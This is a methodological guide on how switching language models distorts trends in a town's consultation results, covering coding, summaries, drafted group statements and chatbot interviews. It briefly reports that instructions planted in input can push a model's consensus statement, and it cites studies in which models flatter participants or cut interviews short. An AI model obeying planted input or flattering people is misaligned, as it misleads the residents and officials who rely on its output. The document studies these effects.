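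The council should also keep the sample out of prompt design, as Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) advise in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*. If staff adjust the prompt until model B does well on those 400 letters, it will probably do worse on the other 1,600, and the correction will be too small. Staff can test prompts on a separate set of letters. Fang and colleagues also recommend drawing a separate human-coded sample from each time period being compared, which the town does by taking 400 letters from each round.

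### Two large tests

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often uncorrected codes lead to the wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 social-science datasets with 18 models, then used the codes to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Comparing the letters from two rounds is the same kind of test.

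The researchers counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's codes and the human codes disagreed about whether there was a statistically significant difference, or about its direction. The error rate was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. GPT-4o found a difference in 26% of the comparisons where the human codes showed none. Where the human codes did show one, it missed the difference in 32% of comparisons and got the direction wrong in another 4%. Even when it got the direction right, its estimate of the size was off by 41% on average.

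High accuracy did not prevent these errors. On one task, some codes with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Errors were no less common on tasks where human coders agreed more with each other. By picking among the models and a few versions of the prompt, somebody who wanted a significant difference could produce one in 94% of the comparisons where the human codes showed none. A council should therefore choose its model and prompt before it sees how they affect the trend.

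Current models may do better, since the study tested nothing newer than Qwen3. But the researchers removed texts on which human coders disagreed, which a council can't do with its residents' letters.

Human codes sharply reduced false alarms, which are findings of a difference that doesn't exist. The false alarm rate was about 10% when the researchers used 100 human codes and ignored the models, and 30% or more when they mixed human and model codes without a correction. One correction method lowered the rate for mixed codes to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human codes. But the corrections also missed many more real differences than uncorrected mixing did, up to 60 percentage points more. With 1,000 human codes and no model, about 20% of all conclusions were still wrong.

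Many of the differences were probably missed because the samples were small, since 100 texts are often too few to detect a difference that shows up in thousands. An uncertain result is still better than a report of a change that did not happen. If the town's margin of error includes zero, the town should say that it could not establish a change, not that opinion stayed the same.

Kostikova and colleagues tested the correction on trends over time, which is closer to what the town needs. They had human labels for 2,184 parliamentary statements and calculated each category's share in each decade. They then kept only about a fifth of those labels, drawn equally from 14 decades, and used design-based supervised learning to estimate the trend in the full set of human labels. They repeated this with 300 different draws.

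| Categories | Typical error in a decade's share, uncorrected | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, such as solidarity or anti-solidarity | 7.7 points | 4.2 points |
| Fine, such as solidarity based on need | 8.6 points | 4.0 points |

For the broad categories, the uncorrected models tracked the rises and falls well, so the correction mainly made the estimated shares more accurate. For the finer categories, it also improved the shape of the trend. The models had overstated solidarity based on belonging to the same group and understated solidarity based on compassion. The correction restored much of the balance that the human coders had found.

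The results were less reliable for rare categories, which may barely appear in a small sample. The correction also slightly worsened the estimates for statements that mixed solidarity and anti-solidarity, because the models had already tracked those well. The study shows that the method can recover the trend people would have found by coding everything, but not that their coding would have been right. This is still good evidence for the correction if a council treats its coders' reading of the codebook as the standard.

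### Using the model's probabilities

A model can also output the probability that a theme applies, such as a 40% chance that "Remember Mill Lane" is about safety. A yes-or-no code would record this as 0, but the correction works equally well with 0.4.

Wang and Li compared the two approaches using GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B. The models coded opinions in news sentences, hate speech in online comments, and types of protest event. The researchers used the codes to estimate differences between groups, such as left-wing and centrist news outlets. Without human correction, probabilities gave smaller errors than yes-or-no codes in only five of nine comparisons. With correction, probabilities gave smaller errors in all nine, by 3% to 21% when the model's output served directly as the predicted code and by 1% to 4% under design-based supervised learning.

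The choice of correction mattered too. For hate speech, 300 human codes alone gave a typical error of 5.2 points. Correcting the models' yes-or-no codes directly gave errors of 5.7 to 6.3 points, worse than using no model. Design-based supervised learning with probabilities gave errors of 4.7 to 4.8 points, lower than human codes alone in all nine comparisons.

Correction can make an estimate less accurate. For protest events, the yes-or-no codes had errors of 3.4 to 4.0 points before correction by design-based supervised learning and 4.3 to 4.4 points after. The models' mistakes seem to have distorted these comparisons so little that correction mainly added sampling noise. But an organiser cannot know this without human codes, and on the news sentences Qwen's uncorrected codes did worse than its corrected ones.

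Saving the probabilities takes little effort, so the town should do it if its software allows. It should not publish them as accurate percentages, since answers given a probability of 40% may be right much more or less often than that.

### When the human coders drift

Human coders can change between rounds too. A coder may become stricter with practice, leave the council, or read letters differently after a serious accident. If people coded the first sample in 2026 and the second in 2027, the correction could make a change in the coders look like a change in residents' concerns.

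The corrected estimate can depend heavily on who does the human coding. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, used human codes to correct a model's estimate of how many posts were educational. The corrected share was 12.7% using one person's codes, 24.0% using another's, and 19.5% using the study's agreed reference codes. A council that used the first person's codes one year and the second's the next would have found a rise of about 11 percentage points, even though the posts were identical.

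Agreement among the German coders also fell between two batches of speeches, from 0.62 to 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Kostikova and colleagues attribute this to the older language in the second batch. That is plausible, since four of the original five coders coded the second batch using the same procedure. But they worked on the batches separately, so a change in their habits could also have contributed.

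The town can largely avoid this problem by coding both samples together. After the second round closes, staff remove the dates and reference numbers from the 400 letters sampled in each year and shuffle all 800 together. The same people then code them with the same codebook. If the coders are stricter than they would have been a year earlier, that applies to both rounds, and any tiredness or leniency towards the end affects both about equally.

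Some letters will still reveal their date, for example by mentioning the bus diversion. Staff should not edit these passages, because they may contain the theme. Coders who remember the accident may also read an old letter about Mill Lane differently than they would have at the time. Mixed coding applies the same hindsight to both years, but does not remove it.

If the council already had people code the first sample in 2026, it should have them code those letters again in the mixed set. Recoding only a few can warn of drift but gives a poor estimate of its size. Suppose the coders go back to 100 old letters, add "safety" to 6 and remove it from 2. The share of letters with the theme rises by 4 percentage points, which could account for most of the 5-point rise. But the standard error of that 4-point change is 2.8 points, so the council could neither dismiss the drift nor subtract it with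 confidence.

The council should also have two people independently code some of the same letters, to show how much the results depend on who does the coding. About 50 letters should appear in the set twice, to show how consistent each person is. Where the two people disagree, someone has to decide which code to use.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) suggests having an expert recheck part of the sample. The expert's decisions are used to correct the human codes, and the corrected human codes are then used to correct the model. The expert should see some letters on which the coders agreed, because two people can make the same mistake. The council must know each letter's chance of being rechecked, as it must for the sample itself.

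Suppose two coders disagree on 60 of the 400 first-round letters, and the council provisionally uses the first coder's codes. An expert rechecks half of these 60 and one in five of the other 340, so each rechecked letter represents 2 letters in the first group and 5 in the second. On balance, the expert removes "safety" from 3 of the disputed letters and 1 of the agreed ones. The correction is therefore 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11 letters, which lowers the human share by nearly 3 points. In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, combining all the human codes in this way gave errors 10% to 17% lower than using only the items an expert had checked.

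The method treats the expert's decision as correct, so it cannot detect drift in the expert's judgement. The same expert should therefore recheck letters from both rounds in one mixed set.

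## Comparing written summaries and drafted group statements

Many councillors will read only the two-page summary, which a model may also have written, not the coded shares. A summary is harder to compare between rounds than a count, because its writer decides what to leave out, what to put first and how firmly to word it. Those decisions vary with the model, the prompt and the person who edits the draft.

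Suppose 160 of the 2,000 first-round letters, or 8%, argue that disabled residents must still be able to drive to the chemist's. One model summarises the full set of letters as "Most residents support the plan, although some raised practical concerns." Another writes, "Residents support the plan but fear that disabled people will lose access to the chemist's." Both summaries are fair, but if the first appeared in the 2026 report and the second in the 2027 report, a councillor comparing them would conclude that a new worry had emerged.

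Quantity words such as "some" and "many" cause the same problem because they don't stand for a fixed share. One model may write "some residents" for 8% of residents, and the next may write "many residents" for the same 8%.

### Scoring summaries claim by claim

To compare the models' summaries, the town needs a standard that comes from neither model. It can build one from the letters:

1. Staff read the human-coded samples from both rounds and write down about 15 claims, including some that few people make. A claim is narrower than a theme. "Parking" covers residents who want more spaces and residents who want fewer, while "the town needs more disabled parking" is a claim. Staff should not take the list from a summary, because it would then favour the model that wrote the summary.
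2. They find the share of letters in each round that make each claim, using one coding model and the correction from the previous section.
3. Each model writes ten summaries of each round, 40 in all, from the same input with the same prompt and word limit. Without a limit, a model that writes longer summaries will include more claims.
4. Staff remove the models' names and shuffle the summaries. One scorer then marks every claim in every summary: 0 if it is absent, 1 if it appears in a list with others, 2 if it has its own sentence, and 3 if it is in the opening or the conclusion. The scorer also notes words such as "some" and "many", and any statement that matches no claim on the list, since the model may have made it up.
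5. Two people score ten of the 40 summaries, drawn at random, without seeing the scorer's marks.

The scorer can be a model, as long as the same snapshot marks all 40 summaries. The people's marks should be compared with the scorer's separately for each model's summaries, because if the scorer misses claims more often in model A's prose, it will exaggerate the difference between A and B. A small town could also do without a model scorer, since one person can mark all 40 summaries in under seven hours at ten minutes each.

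Here are the results for the claim about the chemist's:

| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Letters that make the claim | 8% | 8% |
| Model A's summaries that include it | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Model B's summaries that include it | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Model A wrote the published summary in the first round and model B wrote it in the second. If model A includes a particular claim 20% of the time and model B includes it 90% of the time, the chance that the claim is missing from the first summary and present in the second is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, even though the letters have not changed. Its appearance in the second summary is therefore not evidence that the concern has grown.

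Ten summaries give only a rough idea of how often a model includes a claim. Finding the claim in 2 out of 10 summaries is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. But if two models included the claim equally often, a gap as wide as 2 out of 10 versus 9 out of 10 would occur only about once in 200 comparisons.

Keeping the same model would reduce the problem but not remove it. With model A in both rounds, the claim would still be missing from the first report and present in the second 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). If five claims behaved like this one, the chance that at least one seemed new would be 58%.

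Only the first row of the table measures whether the concern grew. The council should therefore print, beside each claim in the published summary, the share of letters that made it. It can also decide in advance that the summary must include every claim made in at least 5% of letters. Staff then check the draft against the list of those claims and add any that are missing, so the contents depend less on the model.

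Staff need to check the editor's influence separately. If they score both the model's draft and the published version, they can see whether the model or the editor changed "residents fear" to "residents noted".

### How well 18 models represented people's opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) presents DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and ratings for testing models that summarise public input. The researchers asked 300 Americans to answer each of ten questions, on subjects such as tariffs and tipping. Five models then wrote 750 summaries of batches of the answers, with three separate runs for each batch size. Six new participants judged each summary, producing 4,500 sets of ratings. They first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated how well the summary represented that opinion and how informative, neutral and suitable for policymaking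 it was.

The researchers also asked general-purpose models to rate the summaries from the same instructions. Their ratings matched people's poorly, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.4 on any of the four qualities (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). A small model they trained on the human ratings reached about 0.48 overall, against about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. A town that asks a chatbot which of two summaries represents residents better should not put much trust in the answer. Whether a summary mentions the chemist's is an easier question, but people still need to check the model's scoring.

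The study used the trained judge to score 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 mini came first with 0.622, and Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, came last with 0.550. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were all within 0.01 of the top score. The models hardly differed in neutrality.

Swapping one leading model for another may still affect the report. These scores are averages over many opinions, and two models with the same average may leave out different views, just as two coding models can reach the same total from different letters. The judge's scores are also weak evidence of small differences between models. Its ranking of the five original models by how well they represented opinions had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking. With only five models, a random order would do at least that well about one time in six.

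For two of the questions, the researchers collected another 1,000 answers each and asked respondents whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Every model represented these self-described minorities less well than the other respondents. The gap was about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives and up to 0.08 on tariffs, slightly more than the overall gap between the best and worst of the 18 models. A second test used software to find answers with unusual content. Most models represented those less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average, whereas randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap.

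The people who thought they were in a minority and the people whose arguments were unusual overlapped by less than 10%. The first group often wrote hesitantly about common concerns, while the second often didn't realise how unusual their arguments were. The town's list of claims should therefore include several rare ones, and staff should look for letters that make a common point tentatively as well as letters that make an unusual one.

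The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference to the summaries, so shuffling the letters matters less here than when a model generates themes. Summaries improved as models received more opinions, but only up to about 100. Newer models may do better, but a town that gives a model all 2,000 letters at once can't assume the model will take account of every one.

### Canada's consultation on its AI strategy

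Canada's innovation department, ISED, ran a consultation on the country's next AI strategy in October 2025. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports over 11,300 participants and 64,600 answers to 26 questions. A task force of experts also submitted 32 reports. The department used four models to sort the answers and reports into themes: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The last two names, like "GPT-4o" in Consult's record, do not identify a snapshot.

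Human reviewers checked the work at several stages, and the department put the pipeline's success rate at 90% or more. At that rate, about 6,000 answers could still be in the wrong category. Officials then drafted the report from the pipeline's output, paraphrasing some passages and copying others directly.

The report does not give the share of respondents who held each opinion. For example, it states that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent and that "many" were sceptical of generative AI. ISED cautions that its conclusions are summaries and do not give a detailed view of the consultation. But it published the public's answers and the experts' reports, and two outsiders soon analysed them.

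The law professor Michael Geist, in *An Illusion of Consensus*, describes uploading all 32 expert reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asking for the major themes and areas of disagreement. He concludes that the official summary softened the experts' advice and hid their disputes. His main points can be set against the official text claim by claim:

| Geist's reading of the expert reports | The official summary of the same reports |
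|---|---|
| Canada's problem is execution, not research or talent | Asks for better links between research and the market, as one priority among many |
| Slow government decisions are holding the country back | Calls for faster procurement and mentions "risk-averse purchasing", without warning of lost ground |
| Some experts think reliance on grants has become harmful and prefer government contracts | Recommends both procurement reform and grants |
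| Experts disagree about how far and how fast to regulate | Reports "widespread support" for safeguards and streamlined regulation |

In the first two rows, the wordings differ mainly in how strongly they state the claim, which a simple check for whether the claim appears would miss. In the last two rows, the official summary leaves out a disagreement.

*We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, from the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, looks at the public's answers instead. BetaKit's staff listed keywords and counted the entries that contained them. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries, words about harms in 34.6%, words about environmental harms in 27%, and words about productivity in 21%.

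These figures are more useful than "many", but they are counts of words rather than opinions. A mention of "privacy" counted towards harms whether the writer feared for it or thought existing law protected it well enough. People also tend to repeat a question's wording when they answer it, and some of the counted words were in the questions. One question was about how research could remain "ethically grounded", and another was about "emerging security risks".

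The official report's eight themes follow the order of the questionnaire, so AI adoption's position as the second theme does not show how many people raised it. BetaKit relies on that position when it suggests that productivity may matter less to Canadians than the report implies, so its inference is weak.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the model. Geist used different models from the government, but he also asked for disagreements, while the official summary was meant to give main themes and insights. His chatbots received whole reports, whereas the department's pipeline sorted text into categories first. Officials then edited the result for publication, and they may have had political reasons to sound balanced. Geist also did not describe repeated runs, so chance may account for part of the difference. BetaKit changed the method from summarising to counting.

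Teresa Scassa, also a law professor, makes the related point in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that people slant summaries without AI too. She found calls for meaningful regulation throughout the official report but thought its conclusion reduced them to "regulatory clarity" and streamlined frameworks. This slightly overstates the case, because the conclusion keeps a call for strict liability laws. But the emphasis does change, and because it changes within a single document, a reader cannot tell whether a model or an official changed it.

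A researcher could use the open data to test how much the model matters. Two models would each get the 32 expert reports and write ten summaries with a prompt that asks for main themes and ten with a prompt that also asks for disagreements. If, for both models, the dispute over regulation appeared in 1 of 10 summaries under the first prompt and 9 of 10 under the second, the prompt would explain most of the contrast with Geist. If one model reported the dispute under both prompts and the other under neither, the model would explain it. A person could draw up the list of claims to look for in the summaries, since the reports are short enough to read. Pixel Envy's *Engagements on Canada's Next A.I. Strategy* notes that a BetaKit reporter went through all 348 pages.

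The 64,600 public answers could also be used for a similar test. The official report describes a "general consensus" that public trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance, with support from certification standards and independent audits. Anyone can code a random sample of the answers about trust and count how many people asked for audits, how many wanted stricter laws, and how many wanted neither.

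BetaKit found that the department had not explained its prompts or workflows, or how it measured success, so outsiders cannot separate the models' influence from the editors'. The department could do so if it kept the pipeline's drafts. Those drafts may soon be useful, because in July the Government of Canada (2026) announced another consultation, on AI transparency. If officials want to compare the new answers with what people wrote about transparency in 2025, they should have the new models process the 2025 answers too.

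### When people vote on what the model wrote

A model can also draft a statement for a group to accept or reject. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind that looks for common ground between people who disagree. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain the procedure:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
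2. One language model drafts a number of candidate statements, for example 32, that try to express what the group could agree on.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on that person's opinion.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the leading statements to the group.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves and write critiques of the winner.
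6. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements. The participants rank those as well, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The experiment took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the finding that more than 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards.

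In this system, a new drafting model would propose different candidates, and a new predicting model could pick a different winner from the same candidates. Suppose five residents of the town write about the closures, and the system drafts one statement for closing the streets at weekends and another for closing them daily with exemptions for deliveries. The old model predicts that three residents will prefer the weekend plan, so that draft wins. The new model predicts a different preference from one resident's letter, which gives the daily plan three votes, so the group sees that draft instead. Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most to statements that groups endorsed highly, so the predicting model deserves as much attention as the drafting model.

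The balance between majority and minority can also shift. The first statements reflected both in proportion to their size, but after the critiques the system tended to give minorities extra weight. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) stresses that the influence of minorities is an average over the experiments and is not guaranteed in any one group. An organiser who changes models has to measure that balance again.

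High support can also reflect cautious wording. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the experiment cannot show whether participants reasoned their way to common ground or the model found a framing that everybody could accept. In the town, 85% of residents might endorse "The council should make the centre safer while protecting access", while only 55% endorse "The council should close Mill Lane to cars from 8am to 6pm". If the new model writes more vaguely than the old one, support will rise between rounds even if nobody has changed their mind.

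Google DeepMind published the questions and data from its 2023 experiment, so researchers can process the stored opinions again. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses those opinions to test how instructions planted in the input can push a model's consensus statement towards or away from particular views. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reuses the experiment's statements to measure ambiguity, defined as how far readers disagree about the actions a statement supports or rules out. A town could check its own drafts for ambiguity by asking several people whether each one would allow, say, a delivery van on Mill Lane at noon.

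The town can likewise have its new model draft statements from the first round's stored opinions and compare them with the old drafts, claim by claim. It should keep the prompt the same, since *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that a different prompt could make the Habermas Machine bring out disagreement instead of consensus. It should also keep the drafting method the same. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) build a statement piece by piece while searching for wording that suits the least satisfied person, and by their measure this served that person better than a version of the Habermas Machine did.

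The town can regenerate only the first drafts this way. Revising a new draft would require critiques of it, and participants critiqued and voted on only the old ones.

The council should not fill the gap with simulated voters either. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) replayed group discussions with two DeepSeek models in place of people. The share of individuals with the right answer rose from 11% to 33% in the human groups, but to 58% and 85% in the simulated ones. The size of the error may differ for questions about street closures because, unlike the reasoning task, they have no right answer.

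The council can put the winning statement from the first round to residents again in the second, word for word, so that a change in support cannot come from a change in the drafting. It should ask people to rate their agreement with that statement, rather than rank it, before they see any new drafts, because a ranking depends on the alternatives. To learn whether the new model's drafts win more support than the old model's, the council has to show both in the same round and decide at random who sees which.

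## Testing a model that talks with participants

Suppose that, besides collecting letters, the town has a chatbot interview 1,000 residents about the street closures every year, and it changes the chatbot's model before the second round. To find out how the new model affects residents' answers, the town also has to run both models in the same round.

### How an interviewer changes the answers

A change in the model's follow-up questions can change a result even when opinion stays the same. Suppose 30% of residents bring up safety unprompted, and 40% of the others would mention it if the chatbot asked how they cross the town centre. If the old model asks half of the others that question, safety comes up in 44% of interviews (30% + 70% × 0.5 × 40%). If the new model asks all of them, the figure is 58%.

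Recoding the old transcripts cannot correct for the new model's extra questions, because people the old model never asked gave no answers to code. Deleting those questions and their answers from the new transcripts doesn't work either, because each question also affects what people say later.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* shows how much a follow-up question can matter. Its interviewer asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Many first talked about productivity, but when asked what they hoped to gain from it, some said they wanted more time with their families. A model then assigned each person one main category. "Professional excellence" was the largest at 18.8%, and "time freedom" had 11.1%. If half of the people in the time freedom category had given only a first answer about work, professional excellence would have risen to about 24% and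 time freedom would have fallen below 6%.

A prompt only partly controls a model's follow-up questions. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined all 428 turns that a voice interviewer built on GPT-4o took in conversations with 15 university students. The researchers had told it to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of the turns in which it asked anything contained two or more questions, and students often answered only the first. It asked for an example or more detail in only 4.9% of all turns. Zhang and colleagues call these figures a snapshot of one model version, so a town that updates its interviewer should expect them to change.

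Answer length may not reveal such a change. The students' median answer was 18.4 words with the chatbot and 18.6 in a later conversation with a human researcher, although the subject was different. Yet their comments afterwards suggested that they had felt less social pressure with the chatbot and gone into less depth.

The chatbot's tone can also affect what participants say. Its acknowledgements often praised an answer instead of just noting it, and a resident who hears "That's a great point" after criticising the closures may offer more criticism. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which more conversational chatbots led people to reveal more about themselves, but also made them slightly more likely to give answers that would look good. A single update can change a model's tone considerably. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic,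 meaning too ready to agree or flatter, half as often as Opus 4.6 when people wanted guidance about relationships, although that is a different task from interviewing.

An interviewer may also suggest an answer. "Would you accept the closures if ambulances were exempt?" gives a resident an idea that "What worries you about the closures?" does not. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasion was the aim in those tests, so they do not show that an interviewer with neutral instructions sways anyone.

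Finally, a model may refuse to discuss a subject or end the conversation. A resident might write angrily about the driver who killed the cyclist at Mill Lane. One model might respond with a question about what should change at the junction, while another might decline to discuss violence and move on. Some of the interviews that Zhang and colleagues studied ended too early. If frustrated residents give up, changing the model also changes whose answers the town receives.

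### Running both interviewers in one round

In the round when the model changes, a computer should assign each resident at random to the old or the new interviewer. The two groups should then be alike, apart from chance differences, and both answer during the same weeks and after the same news. The town might get these results:

| Interviews that mention safety | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
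| Old interviewer | 44% of 1,000 | 48% of 500 |
| New interviewer | Not used | 58% of 500 |

With the old interviewer, the figure rose from 44 to 48 between rounds, a change of 4 points. In the second round, the new interviewer's figure was 58, so the model effect was 10 points. If the council had switched models without also running the old one again, it would have seen a rise of 14 points and could not have worked out how much of it came from the new model.

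The 4 points still include the effects of other differences between the rounds, such as turnout and news, because random assignment makes the two second-round groups comparable with each other but not with the first round. The 10-point effect does not show which interviewer is better, because the new one may draw out concerns that the old one missed or suggest concerns that participants did not have.

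The split also gives the town a baseline of 58% for the new model. The town can compare this with its result in the third round, when it uses only that model.

A few details of the procedure can decide whether the comparison works:

- The software should make the assignment before the chatbot's first message and record it automatically. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, had respondents type in an identification number, and could not match about a quarter of the interviews to the survey answers.
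- Both interviewers should run until the round closes. If the old one takes the first week and the new one the second, early and late respondents may differ.
- The council should report how many people in each group finished, including those who never got past the greeting. If 90% finish with the new interviewer and 70% with the old, the finishers are no longer comparable groups even though chance assigned everyone at the start.
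- One coding model should process all the transcripts, without any label showing which interviewer produced them. The human-coded sample should include transcripts from both groups, because the coding model may make more mistakes on longer interviews.

The town also has to decide what to do about the prompt. Wuttke and colleagues had written theirs for GPT-4o, and when OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before their fieldwork, they tried it in a pre-test. The new model lost focus and asked so many probing questions that interviews became far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o. The town should use pre-tests to improve the prompt for the new model, then freeze it and compare the new model and its prompt with the old model and its prompt. This will measure the combined effect of changing both, which is what matters for the series. To learn the effect of the model alone, the town would need a third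 group that gets the new model with the old prompt.

### When American reading scores seemed to collapse

Testing agencies have used this remedy for decades. The National Assessment of Educational Progress tests samples of American pupils to track what they know. In its 1985–86 results, reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds had fallen much further in two years than anyone could easily explain. But the organisers had changed the test, including the order of the reading questions and the subjects they appeared alongside.

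In 1988 the organisers gave the earlier booklets and procedures to some randomly chosen groups of pupils and the 1986 ones to others. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick describe the investigation in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). Pupils from the same population scored differently depending on which version they took, which accounted for much of the apparent fall. The questions had largely stayed the same, but changes in their order and surroundings were enough to distort the trend. An interviewing model changes far more than the order and surroundings of questions.

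A town has to plan the comparison before it switches models, because it can't run the old model once it is retired. The assessment, by contrast, could reprint its old booklets and run its experiment two years late.

### How many people the comparison needs

Comparing interviewers takes many more people than comparing coding models, because each resident meets only one interviewer and the two groups will differ somewhat by chance. In double coding, both models code the same letter, so differences between residents cancel out.

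For an answer that about half of people give, the number needed in each group is roughly:

people per group = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives 80% power (the chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists). Detecting an effect of 5 percentage points requires about 1,570 people.

| Model effect to detect | People per group | Both groups together |
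|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 780 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | 8,720 |
| 2 points | 9,810 | 19,620 |

A town with 1,000 participants can put 500 in each group, which is enough to detect an effect of about 9 points. A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed and still distort the trend. If the two groups differ by 4 points, with a margin of error of 6.2 points either way, the result is compatible with both no effect and an effect of 10 points. The council shouldn't merge the groups on the assumption that the interviewers are interchangeable.

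The split also makes the trend less precise, because only the people who met the old interviewer count towards it. With 1,000 people in round one and 1,000 in round two, the margins are:

| Old and new interviewer in round two | Margin on the change between rounds | Margin on the model effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 0 | 4.4 points | Cannot estimate |
| 700 and 300 | 4.8 points | 6.8 points |
| 500 and 500 | 5.4 points | 6.2 points |
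| 300 and 700 | 6.5 points | 6.8 points |

In the example, the rise of 4 points has a margin of 5.4, so the council cannot say that safety came up more often than the year before. The model effect of 10 points is clearly larger than its margin of 6.2. For a council that cares mostly about the trend, a split of 700 and 300 is a good compromise. It widens the margin on the change between rounds by 0.4 points, and the council can still detect if the new interviewer is very different.

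In a longer series, the switch also makes later comparisons less precise. To compare round three with round one, the town adds the change measured by the old interviewer to the change measured by the new one. With an even split between the interviewers in round two and 1,000 people in round three, the combined margin of error is 7.6 points, compared with 4.4 if one interviewer had served throughout.

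The town can recover some precision by asking a related closed question before the interview starts, such as how much safety matters to the resident on a five-point scale, and using the ratings to adjust for chance differences between the groups. If the rating correlates at 0.7 with the interview result, the number of people needed falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of the original. Detecting a 5-point effect would then take about 800 people per group. The adjustment must use only answers given before the model's first message, since the model could have influenced any later ones.

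### When people deliberate in groups

Some models facilitate a discussion among several people, or draft a statement for them as the Habermas Machine does. Everyone in a group sees the same model's output and hears the same arguments, so the town has to assign whole groups to the old or the new model. This makes the comparison less precise because members of a group influence one another.

The usual correction multiplies the number of people by a design effect:

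design effect = 1 + (people per group − 1) × correlation within groups

The correlation measures how alike the members' answers are. It is 0 if they resemble each other no more than strangers do, and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same answer. For discussion groups of ten, the design effect changes the requirements as follows:

| Correlation within groups | Design effect | People per model to detect 5 points | Smallest effect that 500 people per model can detect |
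|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,570 | 9 points |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 2,280 | 11 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 2,980 | 12 points |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 5,810 | 17 points |

A discussion that aims at agreement tends to raise the correlation, so a town should not assume that the first row applies. Smaller groups reduce the number of people needed. At a correlation of 0.1, a town would need about 2,200 people per model with groups of five, instead of 2,980. Adding people to existing groups helps much less than adding groups.

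Treating participants as independent would make the comparison look more precise than it is. With ten people in a group and a within-group correlation of 0.1, a test that ignores the grouping would report a difference between two identical models about 15% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Few towns can recruit enough groups to detect a small effect. But even with 20 groups per model, staff could compare transcripts and might notice that the new facilitator cuts off disagreement or repeatedly calls on the same people.

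### What studies of AI interviewers have compared

None of the recent studies described here randomly assigned participants to an old or a new version of an interviewing model, so the size of a typical model effect is unknown and a town can't use a figure from elsewhere. The GPT-5 pre-test is the most direct evidence that a switch can matter, but Wuttke and colleagues describe it in a few sentences and give no measurements.

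In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) changed their AI interviewer between two waves of calls, in March and April 2025, to a pool of 104 members of an American survey panel. They reduced stuttering and delays, improved speech recognition, and made the system speak when both sides had gone silent. Of the people who answered at least one question, 32% finished the survey in March and 73% in April.

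Part of that rise came from a shorter questionnaire. In April the system chose at random between a version with 123 questions and one with 46, while in March it used only a long one. Among people who got the long version in April, 57% finished, which is still 25 points more than in March. The better interviewer may explain much of that difference, but the questions had also changed, and the calls had moved from a weekend to weekdays. If the researchers had kept the old interviewer for half of the April calls, they could have separated these causes, but the comparison would have been rough because only 41 people started the April survey.

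The same study shows that closed questions offer less protection when a model asks them aloud. If someone answered "liberal" to a question that offered "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal", the March system sometimes recorded "somewhat liberal" without checking, while the April system asked which one the person meant. Comparing the two waves could then have shown more people calling themselves very liberal in April, even if nobody's politics had changed.

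Moving from text to voice can change answers as well. Wuttke and colleagues interviewed people in Germany about migration, assigning them at random to voice, text or a free choice. Their main analysis covers 571 people:

| | Voice | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per person | 609 | 300 |
| Median words per person | 556 | 222 |
| Average length of session | 8.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People who reported no difficulty giving answers | 56% | 79% |

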